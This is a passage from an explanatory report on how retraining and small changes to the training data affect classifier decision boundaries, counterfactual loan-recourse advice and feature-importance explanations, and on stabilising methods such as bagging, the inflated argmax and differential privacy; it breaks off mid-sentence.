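A linear model with one training example shows why the peak can occur. Suppose the model has a single weight and the example's only feature is 0.1. If the example's target score rises by 0.1, the weight has to rise by 1, and so does the score of any input whose feature is 1. If the example also has a second feature, equal to 1, many pairs of weights fit it. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares. With those weights, the same change in the target raises the score of an input whose features are both 1 by only about 0.11.

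When a model has just enough weights to fit the data, there may be only one way to do it, and that may require extreme weights. Adding more weights allows more moderate solutions, which training often finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the peak this way, as a spike in variance, and adds that larger models don't always do better. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians have worked this out rigorously for linear regression and some related models, but there is still no complete theory.

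### Is the peak caused by the data or the seed?

Changing the seed measures run-to-run variation, so the results at width 10 don't yet show whether complicated boundaries are more sensitive to the training data. Somepalli and colleagues also report a similar dip near width 10 when they froze the starting weights and randomised "the sampling process". The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* describes this test as showing the effect of "the ordering of the data", although "the sampling process" could also mean drawing new training examples. If only the order changed, every network learned from the same images, so this test also measured run-to-run variation.

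In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into two random halves, trained a network on each, and compared the scores. They used three different splits at each network width they tested. As width increased, the variance first rose and then fell. The same happened with other network designs and datasets.

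Their results also explain why double descent often doesn't appear. Bias fell steadily as the networks became wider, and it was usually much larger than the variance, so total error fell too. Wrong labels raised the variance enough for its peak to show in the total error.

This is better evidence that sensitivity to the data peaks at intermediate capacity. But the two halves share no images, so this is a far larger change than deleting one record. Differences in the random starting weights may also have contributed to the measured variance.

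Neal and colleagues separated the two causes in networks with one hidden layer. For each width they trained 100 networks, combining ten resampled training sets with ten seeds, and divided the variance as follows:

total variance = (average variance between seeds) + (variance between training sets after averaging over seeds)

Once the networks had more than enough capacity, the variation due to random seeds fell as they got wider. The variation due to the training data rose slowly, then levelled off, and made up most of the variation in wide networks. A wide network may therefore depend on its training set as much as a narrower one does, even if it gives nearly the same boundary with every seed.

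Yang and colleagues found a peak in the variance between networks, but the part due to the data had no peak. Adlam and Pennington (2020) offer an explanation in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. In their analysis, the peak comes from an interaction between the training sample and the starting weights, which means that the effect of changing the data depends on the starting weights. An extreme case with two training sets and two seeds illustrates this. Each entry is the same applicant's score, and the bank approves the loan if the score is positive.

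| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training set A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Training set B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching the training set reverses the decision when either seed is held fixed, but has no effect after averaging over the seeds. Averaging over the training sets also removes the effect of the seed. Near the peak, this is another reason a fixed-seed test like Black and Fredrikson's can disagree with a comparison of averages.

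An experiment in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) fits this account. Cheng and Spiegel trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same images and the same wrong labels every time. Individual networks still had a clear peak in test error, so the peak doesn't require any change in the data. When the researchers averaged the predicted probabilities of 32 or more networks, error no longer rose where the peak had been.

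They also replaced every label with a random one. Near the peak, individual networks had an average test loss of 8.66, which means they made confident predictions about labels that were impossible to predict. An average over eight networks trained with added noise had a loss of 2.30, the same loss as giving all ten classes equal probability. With ordinary training, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but didn't remove it.

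### Rebuilding a boundary from part of the data

Lei and colleagues measured a boundary's variability in two ways. One, algorithm variability, is the churn between networks trained on the same data with different seeds. They measured it for three network designs, each trained in three ways on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten runs per setting. To get plenty of new inputs, they used 100,000 images from an image generator.

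The networks whose predictions varied less between runs also had higher test accuracy. In a separate test with 50 networks of different widths and depths, the rank correlation between variability and accuracy had an absolute value above 0.9. When 20% of the labels were wrong, variability fell, rose and fell again during training, closely following the test error.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two networks that disagree about an image can't both be right, so networks that often disagree must often be wrong. Lei and colleagues prove that

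error rate ≥ 1 − √(1 − algorithm variability)

Summers and Dinneen measured a churn of 10.7% on CIFAR-10. Churn that high requires an error rate of at least 5.5%, and the actual rate was 10.0%. An accurate network has little room to vary, whether its boundary is simple or complicated, so the correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of complexity.

Data variability measures how closely networks trained on part of the training set can match the predictions of networks trained on all of it. For a fraction η of the training set, such as 10%, ε is the share of inputs on which the two groups of networks disagree, using the subset of that size that gives the least disagreement. When η is 100%, ε equals the algorithm variability, so it is zero only if the runs agree completely.

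There are too many subsets to try them all, so Lei and colleagues used a method that ranks the examples by importance. They trained 1,000 networks on 10% to 100% of training sets containing 2,000 to 50,000 images. With larger training sets, ε fell faster as η increased, so a smaller fraction of the examples was enough to rebuild roughly the same boundary.

Low data variability is a different property from insensitivity to one example. The support vector machine described earlier moved its boundary from y = 1 to y = 1.75 when it gained a class 0 example at (10, 1.5). Suppose its training set also had 1,000 more examples well away from the gap. The new example and the class 1 example at (10, 2) would be enough to rebuild the boundary exactly, so ε would be zero for a subset of only 0.2% of the data. But deleting the example at (10, 1.5) would move the whole line back to y = 1. A learner scores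 well on data variability when a small set of examples determines its boundary, and those may be the examples whose removal changes the boundary most.

Lei and colleagues also use data variability to limit the error rate on new inputs. With m training examples, the following holds with probability of at least about 1 − δ:

error rate ≤ Ω + √(4ΩΔ) + 8Δ + ε

Ω = ε + √( ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − η)m) )

Δ = η ln(e/η) + ln(2/δ) / m

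Ω limits how often networks trained on the subset misclassify the examples left out of it. Its second term allows for chance and shrinks as m grows. Δ is a penalty for selecting the subset after seeing the data and grows with η. The final ε covers the difference between training on the subset and training on all the data. The proof requires η to be at most 50% and assumes that the left-out examples are relatively easy. In particular, networks trained on the subset must predict the correct class for each left-out example more often than any other class.

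The formula links variability to accuracy in principle, but the limits it gives here are far too large to be useful. At η = 10%, the smallest fraction in the experiments, Δ is at least 0.33, so 8Δ alone puts the limit above 260%. Even with ε = 0 and an enormous training set, the limit would fall below 100% only if η were below about 2.7%.

### Simple but unstable, complicated but steady

When two classifiers are of different types, their complexity is a poor guide to which is more sensitive to a small change in the data. The tree with one split has about the simplest boundary possible, but correcting a single label made it split on income instead of debt. Nearest neighbour with k = 1 can have a boundary with thousands of pieces, yet deleting a typical example changes very little of it.

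Across the network widths that Somepalli and colleagues tested, fragmented boundaries and poor reproducibility appeared together, near width 10. Networks of width 64 have high capacity, but their slices are smooth and reproducible. These results support a link between fragmented boundaries and variation between runs, but they count against the idea that more capacity always means less reproducibility.

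The direction in which a network grows also matters. When Yang and colleagues made networks deeper instead of wider, the variance increased slightly.

A single training example can still matter when the boundary is smooth. Gamba and colleagues gave wrong labels to 80% of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. Past the peak, wider networks did better on the other 80 classes but not on the corrupted ones. The wide networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a large area around mislabelled images. One wrong label might therefore affect a larger number of similar inputs in a wide network than in a narrower one that also fits that label. Testing this would require correcting single labels and retraining.

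In related work on language models, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) measured how training on a piece of text changes a model's predictions for that text. Among the Pythia models, the effect was stronger and lasted longer in the larger ones. This result doesn't show whether predictions for other texts also change more, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that larger models depend less on each example.

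Adversarial training can make boundaries flatter but less stable. Paiton and colleagues found that it flattened the boundary near images, while Black and Fredrikson reported that, with adversarial training, removing a record from the training data affected up to five times as many people. Lei and colleagues found that it increased disagreement between runs. They used the same batch size throughout, so small batches can't explain their result. But accuracy also fell sharply, which left more room for disagreement.

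Lei and colleagues describe the adversarially trained boundary as more complex, by which they mean that rebuilding it takes a larger share of the training examples. They reject curvature as a measure of complexity because, they argue, it reflects how hard the task is and is difficult to measure with so many input dimensions. Their definition makes complexity a form of dependence on the data, so it can't be used to test whether complicated boundaries are more sensitive. That test needs a separate measure of shape, such as the number of regions or the curvature.

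The link between complicated boundaries and sensitivity to the training data seems to hold best within one type of learner trained on one dataset, as its capacity rises towards the point where it can just fit every label. Nearest neighbour becomes more variable as k falls, and networks become more variable as they approach that point, especially when some labels are wrong. Beyond it, extra width makes networks more alike across seeds, but Neal and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the data. The evidence on width comes from different seeds or large resamples, so a bank that wanted to know whether a shallow tree or a wide network would change less when one customer's record was removed would have to retrain both and compare.

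## Do explanations survive when the classifier is retrained?

A bank decides on loans with a classifier that uses only income, and its boundary is at 50 (in thousands). The bank refuses an applicant who earns 45 and explains that it would have approved the loan at 51. A year later the applicant earns 51 and applies again. The bank has since retrained the classifier on newer records, which moved the boundary to 52, so it refuses the applicant again even though they now earn the amount it gave in its explanation.

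Researchers call advice of this kind recourse. It is usually a counterfactual explanation used as an instruction. Many methods look for the smallest change that works, which leaves the applicant just past the boundary. Suppose the boundary after retraining is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. Advice to reach 51 then fails 31% of the time, while advice to reach 54 fails only 2% of the time but requires the applicant to earn an extra 9 instead of 6.

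### Retraining with almost nothing changed

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often counterfactuals fail after very small changes in training. For each of six datasets, they trained a base network and found counterfactuals for the people in a validation set. They then trained 100 networks, each without one randomly chosen training example, and another 100 that differed from the base network only in the random seed. For a method that looks for the shortest straight-line change, the table gives the average share of counterfactuals that stopped working.

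| Dataset | One example removed | New seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 36% | 56% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 27% | 72% |
| HELOC (US home equity loans) | 55% | 61% |
| Seizure | 64% | 77% |
| Fetal heart recordings | 48% | 49% |
| Warfarin dose | 35% | 30% |

Ordinary predictions change much less often, because most people are not right next to the boundary. In a benchmark from *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), retraining with a new seed changed an average of 4.6% of test predictions across four datasets. On the breast cancer dataset, one of the four, it invalidated half of the counterfactuals from a standard method.

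Advice to an applicant can fail after records are removed from the training data and the classifier is retrained. As with changed predictions, these failures don't show that the content of the removed records mattered, but the advice no longer works for the applicant, whatever the cause.

### Why going further may not help

Black and colleagues found that, for deep networks, a larger change is not a reliable way to make the advice safer, although it always worked in the income example. On Taiwanese Credit, the counterfactuals in the table were on average 3.5 times as far from the applicants' original features as those from another method, yet retraining with a new seed invalidated 72% of them, compared with 24% for the other method. Across all five methods tested, differences in distance accounted for 1% to 17% of the variation in failure rates, depending on the dataset.

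One reason is that moving away from the nearest part of a complicated boundary can bring the applicant closer to another part. Even the margin of the new position doesn't determine whether the applicant will still be approved after retraining. In the ten-point example, the clerical error at 3 created an island of approval under nearest neighbour, where the inputs 3 and 6 both had a margin of 0.5. If the bank corrects the error and retrains, the island disappears, so an applicant at 4 who had taken the bank's advice to move to 3 would be refused, while one who had moved to 6 would still be approved.

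A counterfactual survives retraining if its score falls by less than its original margin above the boundary, so a confident approval can withstand a larger drop. Black and colleagues argue that a counterfactual is also more likely to survive if the network's output changes slowly around it. They prove a limit on how much the network's average gradient there can change, but the limit applies only when the last layer alone is retrained, and it doesn't directly give a failure rate.

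### When the data changes too

Banks usually retrain because they have new data. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained models on one dataset, produced counterfactuals, and tested whether they still held for models trained on a later dataset, a corrected one, or one from another country. The share that failed ranged from none to all.

One pair of datasets recorded bail decisions in 1978 and 1980. Logistic regression was 94% accurate on the older data and 95% on the newer, but 98% of the counterfactuals that a standard method had produced for the old model failed on the new one. For random forests, the failure rate was below 1%. For a linear support vector machine, it was 100% with the standard method and 3% with a method that uses only feature values found in the data. For the same type of model on a corrected version of German Credit, the failure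 rate was 0% with the standard method and 100% with the other.

The experiment didn't include models retrained on the old data, so for networks and random forests some of the failures may come from run-to-run variation. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, so its 98% is good evidence that the data had an effect.

People can also ask a company to delete their data. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) looked for the most damaging deletions. Their algorithm tries deleting each training example in turn, removes the one whose deletion invalidates the most recourse advice, and repeats the search. According to the abstract, two deletions can invalidate up to 95% of this advice. In the main results, it takes about five deletions for linear models and about nine for an idealised, extremely wide neural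 network. Random deletions did far less harm, so ordinary requests would rarely produce this worst case.

The advice can even fail partly because applicants follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) points out that when many applicants do so, they change the data on which the lender trains its next model.

### Advice that allows for retraining

Robust counterfactual methods look for a change that would work on a range of possible future classifiers. If the bank expects the income boundary to end up somewhere between 48 and 52, it advises the applicant to earn just over 52. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, writes the general problem as

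minimise over x′: max over h in H of loss(h(x′), approve), subject to cost(x, x′) ≤ δ

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the advice, H is a set of similarly accurate models, and δ is the largest change the applicant can make. The inner step picks the model least favourable to x′, and the outer step adjusts x′ to improve the result on that model. There may be no advice that every model approves, because the change needed may be larger than δ or the models' approval regions may have no point in common.

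The methods differ mainly in how they choose H. Some allow every weight in the current network to change slightly. *ElliCE* (2026) uses the curvature of the training loss to approximate the set of near-tied models. BetaRCE, one of the methods in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, trains 32 networks on resampled data and looks for advice that nearly all such networks would probably accept. Another, RobX, uses only the current network instead of a set of models. It adds random noise to the proposed advice and checks that the network still approves it with consistently high probability. If not, RobX moves the advice towards a training example that passes this test.

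Stable Neighbor Search, the method that Black and colleagues propose, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches within a fixed radius for the x′ with the largest

∫₀¹ p(t·x′) dt

where p is the predicted probability of approval. This is the average probability along a straight line from the zero point to x′, which represents an average person if the features have been standardised. It favours places where the probability is high and nearly level. On German Credit, it cut the failure rate after a new seed from 56% to 6%, and the average distance from the applicant rose by 39%. On HELOC, the failures disappeared, but the distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71.

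Kostrzewa and Zięba tested robust methods against the same 200 changed networks for each base network. Some had new seeds or designs, some had different training data, and others had small random changes to their weights. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that survived, averaged over all kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

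| Method | Survived, HELOC | Distance, HELOC | Survived, breast cancer | Distance, breast cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard counterfactual | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| Nearest suitable training example | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| APΔS (small weight changes) | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RobX | 100% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |

On HELOC, RobX's advice nearly always survived retraining, but it required more than twice as much change as the standard method's. A stricter RobX setting raised the distance to 1.37 without visibly improving survival. How a method chooses the change matters as well as its size. BetaRCE's advice required only slightly more change than the nearest suitable training example but survived much more often.

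APΔS gives a probabilistic guarantee, but only for small changes to the weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining with a new seed. Retrained networks can make similar predictions with very different weights. In a small trial, Kostrzewa and Zięba enlarged the permitted weight changes to cover independently trained networks, and APΔS found no counterfactuals. APΔS may have done better on HELOC because it allowed for weight changes about six times as large as on the breast cancer data.

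These distances only roughly reflect how hard the advice is for a person to follow. Raising income by one standardised unit may take years, while changing the number of open credit cards by the same amount may take an afternoon. The benchmark also allowed changes to features that people can't alter.

### Do the same features stay at the top?

A lender may list the features that counted most against an applicant instead of suggesting a change. This list can change even if the boundary doesn't. Suppose a classifier approves everyone with an income above 50, and debts range from 0 to 90. One score is income − 50. Another is 100 − debt for people above the income boundary and −10 − debt for people below it, with a steep climb in a narrow strip between them. Both scores give the same decisions and the same counterfactuals. Away from the strip, however, a gradient explanation gives all the weight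 to income for the first score and to debt for the second.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers with identical predictions can have completely different gradients almost everywhere. They also measured how many of the top five features real networks' gradient explanations shared for the same person. On German Credit, two networks trained with different seeds shared an average of only 1.35, and two networks that each lacked a different training example shared about 2.45. One network's explanations for two randomly chosen people shared 1.0, so a new seed changed the explanation almost as much as switching to another applicant. The census income networks were much more consistent, sharing about 4.2 features after a new seed.

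Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used SHAP to rank the features of models that predict whether a shipment goes by air. They retrained each type of model 20 times, each time on a new split of the data, and compared the lists of top five features. They scored the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of features on both by the number on at least one. Lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and lists that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. The average score was 0.80 for gradient boosting (which builds a sequence of small decision trees), 0.76 for random forests, and 0.38 for a small neural network.

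They also averaged each model type's rankings over the retrainings and compared the averages across types. The top-five overlap averaged only 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of one another. Correlations across all 47 features were much higher, at 0.83 to 0.98, because the rankings agreed on which features hardly mattered. This is a reason for caution about favourable results. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), for example, reports average rank correlations across seeds of 0.99 for random forests and 0.91 for neural networks on data from elite football.

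Correlated features make feature rankings especially unstable. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one model may rely mostly on income and an equally accurate one mostly on the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this to prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't rank the two features equally. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

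In gradient boosting, the first tree's choice can have a lasting effect. If it splits on income, the later trees find less left for the ratio to explain. In an idealised model with correlation ρ between the two features, the one chosen first gets

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as much credit as the other, which is 2.8 times when ρ = 0.8. A new seed can change which feature comes first.

### Is a changed explanation wrong?

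One objection is that an explanation only has to describe the model that made the decision, so it should change if the bank replaces that model. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly calculates its values for each model. A bank could also make its explanations stable but inaccurate by giving "low income" as the main reason for every refusal. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) makes the general point that a list of features can stay the same even when those features have little influence on the model's output.

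There is evidence that the models themselves differ. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that changing a model's seed changed its importance scores much more than changing the explanation method's seed did. In the freight study, replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18 percentage points, while doing the same to five random features changed it by 5. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the disagreement between models is real. Their test is good evidence that SHAP finds features each model uses, but it can't confirm the exact order of the top five because it only compares them with random features.

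An explanation that is accurate only for the old classifier is still useful when an applicant asks why the bank refused them last year. "You would have been approved at 51" remains true of that classifier even if the boundary has since moved. But advice to earn 51 and apply again is a prediction about a future classifier, so accuracy for the old one is not enough. An accurate list of reasons can also mislead an applicant who takes it as an assessment of their finances, if an equally accurate model would have given different reasons.

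Averaging importance scores over many retrained models gives a steadier list, with ties between interchangeable features, but the list no longer describes the one model that made the decision. Rawal and colleagues argue that a lender offering recourse should be able to honour its advice. It could do this by using the old classifier to judge anyone who follows the advice within a set time. The applicant then wouldn't need to make a larger change to guard against retraining. The lender would bear the risk instead, because it would have to approve some people whom its newer classifier would refuse.

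## Can a boundary be made simpler or steadier, and at what cost?

Wider networks and the SAM training algorithm gave more reproducible boundaries in experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, but neither offers a guarantee about the boundary learned from another training set. A few methods do, and the simplest is to penalise large weights.

### Penalising large weights

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) call a learner uniformly stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most a fixed amount β. A small β is a strong guarantee because the bound holds even for the most influential example and the input most affected by its removal.

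Linear classifiers can keep this promise. Suppose that training picks the weights w that minimise

(1/m) Σ_i loss_i(w) + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

where m is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose also that no example's feature vector is longer than R, and that the loss is bowl-shaped and never changes faster than the score does, as in logistic regression. At the minimum, the examples' pull on the weights exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Removing one example takes away a pull of at most R/m. The penalty's pull changes by λ for each unit that the weights move, so the weights reach a new balance before they have moved further than R/(λm). The score multiplies the weights by the features, which gives

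change in any score ≤ R² / (λm)

With R = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, removing one example can't change any score by more than 0.01. If λ is 0.0001 instead, the limit is 1, which may be too large to be useful.

A stronger penalty steadies the boundary only up to a point. It also shrinks the weights, which makes the scores flatter, and the flatter the scores, the further a given change in them moves the boundary. Once the penalty is very strong, doubling it halves both the change in the scores and their slope, so the boundary moves as far as it did before the doubling. By then the classifier may also underfit. This argument doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, because their loss isn't bowl-shaped.

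### Steady scores can still change the label

A guarantee that a classifier's scores will change only slightly doesn't guarantee that the predicted class will stay the same. If an applicant scores 0.501 for "approve" and 0.499 for "refuse", lowering the first score by 0.002 and raising the second by the same amount reverses the decision. In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) trace the problem to the last step, where the classifier picks the class with the highest score, because an arbitrarily small change in the scores can change which class that is.

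Any rule for picking a single class has this problem, unless it gives everybody the same class. As the scores go gradually from a clear refusal to a clear approval, the decision has to switch somewhere. But steady scores limit whose decision can change. If removing a record changes each score by at most 0.01, the decision can change only for applicants whose two scores are within 0.02 of each other.

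### Bagging

Bagging steadies the scores of any learner. In a version called subbagging, a bank trains a classifier on a random half of its records, drawn without replacement. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, drawing from the full file each time. An applicant's score is the average of the classifiers' scores.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a guarantee for the ideal case where the bank averages over every possible bag. The scores must be between 0 and 1, but the learner and the data can be anything. Let p be the share of the n records in each bag, and let δ be the share of records whose removal would change a given applicant's score by more than ε. Then

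δ × ε² ≤ (1 / (4(n − 1))) × p / (1 − p)

With 10,001 records and bags half that size, the right-hand side is 0.000025, so at most 1% of the records, or about 100, can move the applicant's score by more than 0.05.

This is because the score from a single bag can't depend heavily on many records at once. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and records enter the bags almost independently, so the amounts of variance due to each record can't add up to much more than that. With half-size bags, if each record is removed in turn, the squares of the resulting changes in the average score add up to at most about 1/4.

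The ten-point example comes close to this limit. Suppose the example at 3 is mislabelled, the learner is nearest neighbour with k = 1, and each bag holds five of the ten examples. The input 3 gets class 1 in 127 of the 252 possible bags, so its score for that class is 0.504. Removing the mislabelled example lowers the score to 0.008, while removing any other example changes it by only 0.05 or 0.06. The squares of the ten changes add up to 0.27, just under the exact limit of 0.28 for ten examples.

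One record can still have a very large effect. Soloff and colleagues show that nobody can guarantee a change smaller than p for the most influential record without making assumptions about the learner. Bagging therefore doesn't rule out the case that worried Black and Fredrikson, in which one stranger's record decides whether somebody gets a loan. Smaller bags give more protection, but they leave each classifier with less data to learn from. With bags of four, the score at 3 falls to 0.42 and the input goes back to class 0.

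The guarantee holds even if the individual classifiers are unstable. In a simulation with 200 features, Soloff and colleagues found that logistic regression with very little penalty was highly unstable when trained on 500 examples and fairly stable when trained on 1,000. They also used subbagging to average classifiers that were each trained on half of the 1,000 examples. The average was about as stable as a single classifier trained on all 1,000, even though the classifiers being averaged were unstable. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee to cases where several examples are removed.

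In practice, bagging uses a limited number of bags, which adds random error. For the bank with 10,001 records, about 4,800 classifiers are enough to guarantee that a randomly chosen record has at most a 2% chance of moving a score by more than 0.1.

### Returning more than one label

Any rule that always picks one class can flip near a tie, so Soloff and colleagues let the classifier return several classes when the scores are close. Their rule, the inflated argmax, includes a class if changing the list of scores by less than ε could make that class win by at least ε/√2. With two classes, the rule returns both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2. For ε = 0.05, the bank would answer "approve or refuse" to anyone whose approval score is between about 0.482 and 0.518.

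Combined with bagging, this gives a guarantee about the answers themselves. With L classes, the share of records whose removal would produce an answer with no class in common with the original is at most

(1/ε²) × (1 − 1/L) / (n − 1) × p / (1 − p)

For two classes, 10,001 records, half-size bags and ε = 0.05, this is 2%. For any applicant, the other 98% of records can't change a plain "approve" to a plain "refuse".

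Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST with a small convolutional network and 1,000 bags. They made 500 deletions, each removing a single training example, and counted how often each of 10,000 test images got an answer that shared no class with its original answer. The last column shows the result for the image where this happened most often.

| Method | Returned only the correct class | Average number of classes returned | Deletions that changed the answer, worst image |
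| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network, highest score | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagging, highest score | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Bagging, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Only the two parts together removed every complete change of answer, and the combined method still returned the single correct class slightly more often than one network did. Part of the single network's instability may have come from variation between training runs, which bagging also averages out.

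The result depends on what counts as a change. A lenient measure records no change when an applicant's answer moves from "approve" to "approve or refuse", because the two answers share a class. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, compared this measure with the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of classes in both answers by the number in at least one. For a neural network with bagging, the inflated argmax reduced average instability from 1.1% to almost zero by the lenient measure. By the Jaccard measure, average instability was 1.2%, no better than with bagging alone, although the worst case fell from 91% to 49%.

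A double answer also leaves the decision to somebody else. If the bank passes these applicants to a loan officer, their outcome depends on which officer they get. That may be better than a decision that depends on a stranger's record, but the stability guarantee doesn't cover the officer's decision.

### When bagging makes a classifier less stable

Edelhertz and colleagues trained classifiers to assign deaths to one of five broad causes, using interviews in which relatives describe the person's symptoms before death. Health workers use these interviews where full autopsies are rare. The training data covered 6,115 deaths in four countries, and the test data covered 1,726 in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. The researchers removed one training record at a time and compared plain classifiers with versions that combined 500 models, each trained on a random sample half the size of the training set.

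| Classifier | Predictions changed per removal, plain | Predictions changed per removal, bagged | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, bagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 15.5% | 1.1% | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 15.9% | 0.3% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Decision tree | 0.2% | 1.3% | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0% | 1.9% | 38.5% | 39.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.1% | 0.5% | 59.3% | 60.4% |

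Bagging made the two unstable classifiers much more stable but made the stable ones less stable. For the death whose prediction by the tree was most fragile, the share of removals that changed the prediction rose from 16% to 91%.

The random choice of bags probably explains most of this. If half of 500 bagged classifiers vote for a class, chance alone makes the vote vary by about 2 percentage points between sets of bags, which is enough to flip a close case. Halving that variation takes four times as many bags. Edelhertz and colleagues tested this with naive Bayes, another simple classifier, by drawing new bags from unchanged data. They found practically the same instability, even with 2,500 bags.

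The tree's stability also depended on the size of the change. When the researchers resampled the whole training set instead of removing one record, 31.7% of the plain tree's predictions changed, compared with 12.5% for the bagged version. Breiman's description of trees as unstable is therefore consistent with the 0.2% in the table. Bagging may help a developer who will replace most of the data, but one who expects only occasional deletions may do better without it.

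### Differential privacy

Bagging can't give a strong guarantee for the most influential record, but differential privacy can. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, describe a randomised algorithm as differentially private if changing a single record has only a small effect on the distribution of its outputs. Formally, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs,

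P(A(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) is in O) + δ

where A is the learning algorithm, and small values of ε and δ give more privacy. (These symbols have different meanings here from those in the bagging guarantee.) Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and suppose that 60% of training runs approve an applicant. After a change to any one record, between 55.8% and 63.8% of runs would still approve them. For any applicant at all, the chance of approval can change by at most 5 percentage points.

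A private learner gets this guarantee by adding random noise to its calculations, so two runs on the same data may differ more than two runs of an ordinary learner. The guarantee applies to an applicant's chances, so a second run may still give a different decision.

Limiting one record's influence also lowers accuracy, because the limit applies to records that a learner needs to memorise. With ε = 0.1, a record's presence can raise the chance of predicting its own label by at most 5 percentage points. In Feldman's example with many rare kinds of input, failing to fit these rare inputs lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

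### Getting the same boundary from new data

A bank might also want the same boundary after collecting an entirely new sample from the same population. In *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) call a learner globally stable if there is some particular classifier that it outputs with at least a fixed probability each time it trains on a fresh sample.

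Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, apply this to families of classifiers. A family has global stability ρ if, for every error rate above zero, some learner has probability at least ρ of returning one particular classifier whose error is below that rate. The sample size may depend on the error rate, but the same learner and sample size must work for every population on which some member of the family makes no mistakes. The particular classifier may differ between populations.

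Single thresholds on the real line fail this test for every ρ above zero, meaning that no learner can return exactly the same threshold from fresh samples with a fixed positive probability at every level of accuracy. They fail even though their boundary is one point, about the simplest possible, and the test includes no label noise.

The reason involves a game in which an opponent shows a player one input at a time, the player guesses its class, and the opponent reveals the answer. The opponent's answers must always fit some threshold. The opponent's best strategy is to pick an input in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be, then reveal whichever class the player didn't guess. This forces ten mistakes when there are 1,024 possible inputs, but there is no limit on the real line. The largest number of mistakes an opponent can force is called the family's Littlestone dimension.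 The 2020 proof and earlier work together show that a family has positive global stability exactly when this number is finite.

(Chase and colleagues assume that the inputs can be listed one by one, as fractions can. Their result still rules out a learner for the whole real line, since such a learner would also work for fractions.)

Differential privacy has the same limit. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) shows that no private learner with the usual small values of ε and δ can learn thresholds over an infinite set of inputs with even modest accuracy.

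Computers store numbers to a limited precision, which makes the number of inputs finite. Even then, Chase and colleagues show that the global stability of thresholds on a grid with at least four points is only 1/2. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (2025) gives 1/2 as the upper limit for any non-trivial statistical task. If a population changes gradually from one where a low threshold is right to one where a high threshold is right, the learner's chance of returning each threshold also changes gradually. At some point its most likely answer has to switch, and at that point two answers are equally likely, so neither can have a chance above 1/2.

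Exact reproduction gets harder as a family's capacity grows. Chase and colleagues prove that global stability can't exceed 1/d for a family with VC dimension d, so it is at most 1% when d = 100. But low capacity isn't enough to make exact reproduction possible, since it is still impossible for thresholds on the real line, which have a VC dimension of 1.

### Sharing the random choices

The limit of 1/2 disappears if both training runs share their random choices. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, require that

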